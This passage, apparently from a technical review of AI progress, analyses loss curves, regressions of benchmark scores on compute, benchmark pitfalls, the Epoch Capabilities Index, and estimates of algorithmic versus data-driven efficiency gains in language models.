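| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not specified |

Small differences in loss per token add up over long outputs. The loss fell by 0.23 per token from GPT-3.5 to the model that began solving open problems, which makes a typical ten-token stretch of the code about ten times as probable.

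The chart plots loss against the date of release or evaluation, so it isn't a scaling law. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would like to see training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from more compute and how much from better methods. Pachocki attributes most of the steep drop in 2026 to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI systems helping with the work.

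He lists four problems with the measure himself. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their numbers are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach. He expects that near this floor, smaller reductions in perplexity will go with larger leaps in ability.

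The missing floor makes it hard to say how much progress the series shows. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed a quarter of the reducible loss if the floor for this code were 0.3, and almost half if it were 0.6.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, soon reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model (quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). This figure can be compared with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same test set, with OpenAI's permission, and its model has the same tokenizer. Suleyman says MAI-2 Base is in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggests that developers with other tokenizers report the loss per byte of text.

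The tokenizer may also affect OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the larger vocabulary OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary fits more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If tokens became 10% longer, a model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 1.00 without the model being any worse. This could hide progress between GPT-4 and its successors.

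This matters because the chart is nearly flat for a long stretch. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar losses. He takes this to mean that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. According to him, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects instead that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out text is small. Recomputing the whole series per byte, on a larger and public text, would test whether the shape is an artifact.

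If the flat stretch is real, it is strong evidence against inferring a model's abilities from its loss alone, since models with nearly the same loss differed greatly in what they could do. The link between a loss of 0.76 and open mathematics problems is only weak evidence for making that inference. Pachocki drew the link after the fact, and he writes that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Many other things at OpenAI were also improving over the same months. His forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive result from such a model would seem to confirm it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin raised the same objection to the strong scaling hypothesis.

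## Comparing benchmark gains with compute across published models

Few researchers outside the large developers can train their own ladder of models. But anyone can collect the benchmark scores of published models, estimate how much compute went into training each one, and fit a curve. A common regression is

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = a + b\,\log_{10} C_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ between 0 and 1, $C_i$ is its training compute, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever compute doesn't explain. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and 2.2 at 90%. A straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in the score itself. With $b = 0.8$, ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to 69%, but from 90% only to 95%.

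*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) was an early attempt to predict benchmark scores from compute by pooling models from different families in one fit. For models with ten times the compute of those fitted, the average error was 6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points on individual tasks. An 18-point error is too large for most planning, though the single-task forecasts still beat chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites Owen for the further point that forecasts are especially hard before models reach the steep part of the S-curve.

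### Replacing many benchmarks with a few ability scores

Pooling model families is risky because some turn compute into ability much more efficiently than others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) addressed this by relating compute to ability scores, and those scores to performance on the task of interest. To get the scores, they applied principal component analysis to the standard benchmark results of 77 base models from 21 families. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark results that capture most of the differences between models. One sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasised mathematics and code and a third for programming brought the total to about 97%.

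With $S_m$ for the ability scores of model $m$ and $E_m$ for its error on a new task, their law has two parts:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \ln\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are specific to the model's family $f$, while $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every family. Within families, the main ability score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

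In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 models with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then used it to predict the performance of 30 larger ones. On tasks that others had called emergent, ability scores predicted the larger models' performance far better than raw compute did. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, with good results.

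These forecasts use results on easier tasks to predict results on harder ones. A model has no ability scores until someone has trained it and run the standard benchmarks. Forecasting an untrained model's performance still requires the constants for its family, and a typical family has only three to five models to estimate them from.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main ability score is largely a stand-in for model size, and that the method overfits the chosen benchmarks because it ignores measurement error. Kearns reports that a model that separates size, ability and error predicts held-out benchmarks better.

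### Better methods that look like more compute

The biggest problem with these regressions is that compute and methods improve together. Suppose that the compute of leading models grows 5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, and scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, the product of the two. Each year adds $\log_{10} 5 = 0.70$ orders of magnitude of compute and $\log_{10} 3 = 0.48$ of efficiency, so scores rise by 11.8 points. A regression on compute alone credits all 11.8 points to the 0.70 orders of compute, which gives 16.8 points per tenfold increase. This is too high by a factor of

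$$\frac{\log 15}{\log 5} = 1.68$$

The damage depends on what the forecaster does with the slope:

| Change | Actual gain, points | Forecast from raw compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute × 5, efficiency × 3 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Compute × 10, same methods | 10.0 | 16.8 |
| Same compute, efficiency × 3 | 4.8 | 0 |

A forecast that extends the trend in benchmark gains with compute across published models is right as long as compute and efficiency keep growing in the same proportion as before. It would be wrong about how much more compute would improve scores today, or about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

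The full factor of 1.68 applies when compute rises steadily with date, as it roughly does among frontier models. In general, the factor is $1 + \mathrm{cov}(\log A, \log C)/\mathrm{var}(\log C)$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $C$ is compute. If the sample covers three years evenly and compute also varies around its yearly trend with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the factor drops to 1.18. Including small recent models therefore helps separate the effect of compute from that of time.

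One remedy is to measure how capability rises with compute within model families that share a training recipe. Ho and colleagues did this for three generations of Llama, using a general capability score they built from many benchmarks. A tenfold increase in compute raised this score by 0.28 to 0.46 units, depending on the generation. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 units apart. Each estimate is based on only four models, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 had the smallest gain.

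Another remedy is to include release dates in the regression. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with separate terms for three periods and for each major developer. The benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and the full regression left 47% unexplained. Among models from the major developers, one at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, even after adjusting for date and developer. Many models in the sample share a base model with others, so it contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

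Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute drives progress at the frontier. The best score in their data rose from 30.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. They estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. At a slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, that difference would produce a gain of 2.9, more than the observed gain.

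The slope is a weak point in this argument. In a fit to only the larger models from major developers, each tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by just 0.47. At that rate, the same growth in compute would raise the log-odds by 1.7, or about two thirds of the gain. This lower slope comes from only 61 models and may be too low, but it suits a comparison of frontier models better than a slope estimated mostly from small models.

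In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what the best models, rather than average ones, achieve at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve meant to have 98% of models below it, then checked what share of models from the next period fell below it. On four of six benchmarks, that share was within 2 percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, too many new models scored above the curve, which is consistent with methods for mathematics improving quickly.

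The stable results are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the periods lasted only three months and Zhang and colleagues tested only the range of compute that both periods covered, so they didn't extrapolate to larger models. On their main measure, a flat line that ignored compute had only 26% more error than the curve. Over longer periods, they estimate large changes, with the best score for a 13-billion-parameter model rising from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better methods account for only part of that rise, because developers also trained later models of that size on more text.

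### What can go wrong with the scores

Progress is hard to measure when scores are close to a benchmark's maximum. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model of that name, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems, so a score of 98% means 42 correct answers. The difference between 41 and 42 correct answers is 0.72 in log-odds. At a slope of 0.79 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, that one extra answer would correspond to an eightfold increase in compute. With all 43 correct, the log-odds are infinite and the regression can't use the score.

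Faulty questions can lower a benchmark's ceiling without anyone noticing. On SWE-bench Verified, models fix real software bugs and automated tests check the results. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no honest solution could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be around 84%. Anyone fitting a curve with an assumed ceiling of 100% would then mistake the flattening near 84% for weaker returns to compute.

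Scores also depend on the harness, the software that feeds the test to the model and keeps track of its work. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules an AI agent has to discover by playing. In the benchmark's Standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with this harness, at a cost of about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness for $18,817, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none.

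Many news stories, including TNW's, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The difference between Astra's two scores accounts for 37 points of that 92-point gap. Sol's result was just as sensitive to its setup. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies the two settings as keeping the model's earlier reasoning and compacting its record of the game. A regression that mixes harnesses would attribute such differences to compute or efficiency.

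Contamination, which happens when test questions get into the training data, can produce the same illusion. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by comparing each model's score with its score on MATH-500, a test that predates all the models. If models released after the competition had memorised its answers, they should do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict. Among 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.15$). This comparison can't rule out modest contamination, and it could miss contamination if newer models had seen more of both tests.

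### What can go wrong with the compute

A regression on training compute leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so the same trained model can score quite differently depending on how long those chains are. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on this additional compute. When they included those models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor. Excluding reasoning models also removes much of the recent frontier. Ho and colleagues report that every model in their data that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

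Post-training also complicates comparisons based on training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The estimate covers the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 to develop once experiments are included. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. At their average slope within the Llama families, that difference would normally take about 28 times the compute. In a regression on training compute, GPT-5 would therefore appear at least 28 times as efficient as GPT-4.5, even though some of the improvement came from using more compute on each answer.

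Nobody outside the company that makes a closed model knows its true compute figures. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a staff member says that compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Random errors in compute estimates flatten the fitted slope. If true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and the estimates are typically off by a factor of three, the fitted slope will be about 19% too low. This partly offsets the error from omitting efficiency, but the two are unlikely to cancel exactly.

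A wrong estimate for one important model can matter more. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at $10^{27.6}$ FLOP, based on an outside estimate that looks high. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP for pretraining to continue the roughly hundredfold growth between earlier GPT generations, and the article calls even that figure staggering. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, the contribution of compute to the frontier gain falls from 2.9 to 2.1 in log-odds. The total gain is 2.5, so compute would no longer explain all of it. Scaling remained the main source of frontier growth when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from the same outside source, so that finding is more secure than the claim that compute explains the entire gain.

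### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks tend to reach their ceilings within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single one can follow progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 of them, using models that took several tests to connect the easy tests to the hard ones. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

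In this formula, $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (not its compute), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 90% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one. The model's capability is then 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 22 points below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 44 points apart. An older model that scores 50% on the easy benchmark is therefore 44 points below a newer model that scores 50% on the hard one, even though the two models have not been tested on the same benchmark. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The formula determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at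 150.

The slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI but about 35 on WeirdML, although the two are equally difficult. The same percentage-point gain can therefore mean nearly three times as much progress on one benchmark as on another, and the index corrects for this. The index can also distinguish models that all score near 100% on easier tests, because it includes results from harder ones. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

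This comparison works only while hard enough tests exist. Most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are.

Combining benchmarks doesn't correct faulty questions, contamination or inconsistent harnesses, though an error in one benchmark matters less when a model has been tested on many. If better harnesses inflate the scores of all new models, averaging won't remove the error. The index doesn't use compute data, but anyone who plots it against compute still has to guess how much compute closed models used.

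A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model is relatively good or bad at. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Comparing humans with AI is even harder, because some tests are trivial for people and difficult for models. For this reason, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four separate abilities for each test-taker. Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics.

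### Steady gains from exponential inputs

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by Toby Ord, asks whether the relation between compute and performance is as impressive as the charts suggest. When performance rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. In most fields, an approach that needed such increases for each visible improvement would be considered to scale badly.

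Returns to compute look no better when measured by loss. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The Chinchilla curve bends away from a power law, which makes the returns worse.

Ord adds that better algorithms don't change this relation. If efficiency triples, every result takes a third of the compute, but the next gain still requires multiplying compute by the same factor. This is true for a developer choosing a compute budget at a given date. Over several years, though, repeated tripling makes efficiency grow exponentially. In the earlier example with 5-fold growth in compute and 3-fold growth in efficiency, scores would keep rising at about 40% of the previous rate even if developers stopped increasing their compute budgets.

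The main reply, which Ord largely accepts, is that small improvements in loss or test scores can make a model much more useful. For example, an agent that makes slightly fewer mistakes per step can finish much longer jobs. Ord notes that financial returns could grow faster than technical measures of quality, and possibly faster than compute, which would explain why a few companies invest as much as they can. Another objection is that dividing one by the loss is an arbitrary way to define accuracy.

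Ho and colleagues' results allow a rough check. They compared their capability scores with time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is how long people take over the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The best-fitting relation was

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Within the Llama families, capability rose on average by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of compute. Substituting one into the other makes the time horizon grow as compute to the power of $3.69 \times 0.168 = 0.62$. Ten times the compute would then allow tasks about four times as long, and doubling the length would take about three times the compute.

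These returns still diminish, but they are far better than a 20th power suggests. The exponent is uncertain because the calculation combines a slope from three Llama families with a relation across many developers' models. The range of slopes within those families alone gives exponents from 0.44 to 0.74. Task length is only one measure of usefulness, and a customer who needs a job done reliably may gain little from a model that finishes it half the time.

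## Separating the contributions of compute, data and algorithms

A new language model usually has more training compute, better data and better methods than its predecessor. Comparing successive models therefore shows how much performance improved, but it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Researchers usually measure the effect of methods as a residual: they estimate how much improvement the extra compute should have produced and attribute the rest to algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that extra inputs don't explain. The residual usually includes the effect of better data, so the word "algorithmic" is misleading.

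### Why history barely separates them

Suppose developers increase compute fourfold every year, and the loss above the floor falls by 20% every year. If that loss depends on compute $C$ and algorithmic efficiency $A$ as $(AC)^{-a}$, very different explanations fit the record exactly:

| Exponent $a$ | Yearly fall in loss from compute alone | Yearly growth in efficiency needed to explain the rest |
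|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 22-fold |
| 0.10 | 13% | 2.3-fold |
| 0.15 | 19% | 1.1-fold |

More models on the same trend would not help researchers choose between these rows. Choosing requires either an exponent from a controlled experiment or models that used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their date.

Relying on unusual models is risky because developers choose their own budgets. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias estimates of algorithmic progress in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, a regression attributes some of the gains from their methods to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. The estimate is too high if good methods let developers lead the market with less data. In simulations where data efficiency grew by 45% a year, the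 estimated growth was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much the quality of methods is assumed to vary between developers.

### The 2024 estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 400 language models, mostly from published papers, with scores on Penn Treebank or one of two sets of Wikipedia text. For 231 of these, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and dataset size. They then added time to the Chinchilla formula:

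$$L = E + \frac{A}{\left(N e^{g_N (Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{g_D (Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here $Y$ is the publication date and $Y_0$ a reference date. The rates $g_N$ and $g_D$ measure how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Because compute is roughly $6ND$, effective compute grows at the rate $g_N + g_D$ even if $N$ and $D$ stay the same. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model and compared them by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss. Their preferred version has no floor on the loss, because they could not estimate one from the data.

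In this version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold reduction per year (1.8 to 6.3). Ho and colleagues extrapolated to a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. The total is very sensitive to the rate. The 22,000-fold figure uses a slightly faster estimate pooled from the ten best versions, whereas halving every 8.4 months gives only about 7,400-fold over nine years. The researchers did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in the data.

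They acknowledge that the contributions of compute and methods are hard to separate in their data. Versions of their equation in which the exponents changed over time predicted the models left out of the fit almost as well as the preferred version did, so they could not tell from the data whether better methods save the same share of compute at every scale or a larger share at larger scales.

Whitfill found that the fitted data exponent $\beta$ is about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in experiments that held the methods fixed. A data exponent that is nine times too low would make the estimated growth rate about nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by this factor would cut the yearly saving from 2.7-fold to 1.1-fold. But the experimental exponent comes from a formula with a floor, and leaving out the floor lowers exponents. The 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found without a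 floor is a fairer comparison, and using it would cut the saving to about 1.5-fold. Whitfill calls the ninefold correction a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset.

### Why later estimates are higher

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues got around part of the identification problem by adjusting capability scores for compute with the average slope from the three Llama families, 0.168 per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among frontier models, the adjusted score rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

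$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The uncertain slope appears in an exponent, so small errors in it greatly change the estimated yearly savings. The estimates are about 5-fold and 4-fold for the first two Llama families, but 20-fold for Llama 3.1. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. For each level of a benchmark index, it takes the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line to their compute over time. The median line gives 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights gives 57-fold.

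The individual lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* are much less stable than that range suggests. One gives 2-fold a year from two models released five weeks apart, and another gives 30,000-fold from six models released within seven months. Overall, the author expected 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

The choice of capability level can change such estimates greatly. For image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months (a 3-fold reduction per year), while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months (about 250,000-fold per year). Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. Nearly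 all the progress on the hard target then looks algorithmic.

| Estimate | What it measures | Models from | Yearly compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, text loss | Loss in pretraining | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, combined benchmarks | Capability at the frontier | Mostly 2023–2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Matching an earlier capability | 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

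These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Catching up is easier when a developer can train on the outputs of a better model, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute needed to train BERT in the first place, so the frontier estimate leaves out distilled models. Benchmark scores also rise when developers train specifically for the tests or when models use more compute on each answer, and neither has much to do with pretraining efficiency.

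A review by Epoch AI found published estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review's author, who also worked on the 2024 estimate, guesses that the rate is 10-fold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold rate implies a roughly millionfold gain between them. The author doubts that changes in architecture alone could explain a gain that large.

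### Retraining old recipes

Researchers can avoid the identification problem by training their own models with the old and new recipes, because they then control the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with small models. They compared recipes by the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old recipe needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new one needs to reach the same loss.

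In one study, researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimizer, the normalization or the way the model represents word order. Most of these changes gave a gain of less than twofold. Together, all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that was common in language modeling before transformers. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Some improvements evidently overlap, so combining results from separate papers can exaggerate progress.

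Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other research for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models. This raised the total to about 76-fold, still far below the historical estimate of 22,000-fold. Either that estimate was much too high, or some improvements help large models far more than small ones.

### Gains that grow with compute

A new training recipe can improve a scaling law in two ways. If it saves the same share of compute at every scale, it shifts the curve sideways on a log scale without changing the exponent. If it raises the exponent, its advantage grows with compute.

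Suppose the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-0.15}$ with an old recipe and $C^{-0.16}$ with a new one, and the two are equal at $10^{18}$ FLOP. To match the new recipe at compute $C$, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{C}{10^{18}}\right)^{0.16/0.15 - 1}$$

This advantage is 1.36-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 3.4-fold at $10^{26}$. Researchers using a ladder from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP would have trouble distinguishing this growth from a constant 1.17-fold gain, because at either end of the ladder the two differ by only about 2% of the loss above the floor. If that loss is around 1 nat, the difference is about 0.02 nats, which is close to the variation Kaplan and colleagues expected between random seeds.

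Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger difference between LSTMs and transformers. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each. After subtracting a loss floor of 1.9, they fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. An early-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, which they treat as nearly the same as the modern one, but over five orders of magnitude of compute the difference would still multiply the modern version's advantage by 1.7.

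Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352 |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The total gain is equivalent to a 2.1-fold improvement each year from 2012 to 2023. On a log scale, 88% of it comes from the two changes whose benefit grows with compute. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the same improvements give only about a 20-fold gain. This suggests that developers with large compute budgets gained far more from the new methods than those with small ones.

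The 3.7 figure is calculated from the printed Chinchilla constants, which include rounding and fitting errors that Epoch AI later found. Epoch AI's refitted constants give about 2.3. Using the lower figure wouldn't change the total, because the transformers in the experiments didn't follow Kaplan's rule, but it would attribute more of it to the change of architecture.

The extrapolation is a bigger worry. By the $6ND$ formula, the largest transformer run took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, so the result is extrapolated by a factor of around 65,000. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, but every model processed only 128 tokens at a time, which probably understates the advantage of transformers, since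 they are good at using long contexts. The experiments provide good evidence that the advantage grows with scale, but little evidence of its size at $10^{22}$ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result conclusive evidence against a single efficiency multiplier, which seems too strong for a result that relies so much on extrapolation.

If gains grow with scale, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer each year without inventing anything new. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the same change of architecture brings a larger gain at each larger scale. If the baseline is an ordinary transformer, the gain is about twofold at every scale, so the growth rate is zero. The residual that a historical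 study attributes to algorithms can therefore rise every year just because compute budgets rise.

Rare events like the switch to transformers may not be the only way to change the exponent. Earlier work, including that of Hestness and colleagues, mostly found that architecture moved the curve without changing its slope. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues report an exception in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026). Their best design starts training with a shallower model and, between halfway and four-fifths of the way through, copies the middle layers to make the model deeper. It also normalizes the model's internal vectors between groups of layers and adds back the output of the early layers.

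The researchers trained each design at a series of compute budgets from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP and tuned each one separately. The growing model's compute advantage over a standard transformer rose from 1.30-fold at the smallest budget to 1.55-fold at the largest. Adding only the normalization step, without the growth, also improved the scaling exponent, but this improvement was hidden when the model used the standard transformer's settings.

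To test the law, they repeated the ladders on a different dataset and trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, using about eight times the largest compute in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. The two fitted curves imply a 1.8-fold advantage at that scale and, when extended to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a 2.7-fold advantage.

This is better evidence than a fit to the ladder alone, but it tests only one of the two curves, because the 1.8-fold figure compares the growing model with a standard transformer's extrapolated loss. The prediction error is also large compared with the expected change in the advantage. With Epoch AI's Chinchilla constants as a rough guide, 0.03 in loss at that scale is worth about 1.4 times the compute, while the advantage was supposed to grow by only about 1.1-fold beyond $10^{20}$ FLOP. If a standard transformer also did better than its curve predicts,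 the advantage might not have grown at all. Training one at the same budget would settle this.

Chen and colleagues also report that the large model matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a combined benchmark score with about a twentieth of the compute, though they caution that the GPT-3 score is an estimate from a separate evaluation. If their 1.8-fold estimate is right, the new design explains only a small part of that saving, and the remaining factor of about 10 would come from better data and other changes since 2020.

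### Better data or better models

None of these experiments measures the contribution of better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented language model. The earliest text collection was OpenWebText, which contains pages linked by Reddit users, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

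Patel and Han compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because losses on a fixed text would have favored models trained on similar text. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in models was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The two were mostly independent, with separate effects of data and model explaining 88% of the variation in scores.

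Multiplying the gains gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. On a log scale, data account for about two thirds of that. This method is more direct than any historical regression, but the result covers only small models and these benchmarks. Selecting text that resembles exam questions or clear explanations could raise multiple-choice scores more than other abilities. A test on programming or long documents might show a different split between data and algorithms.

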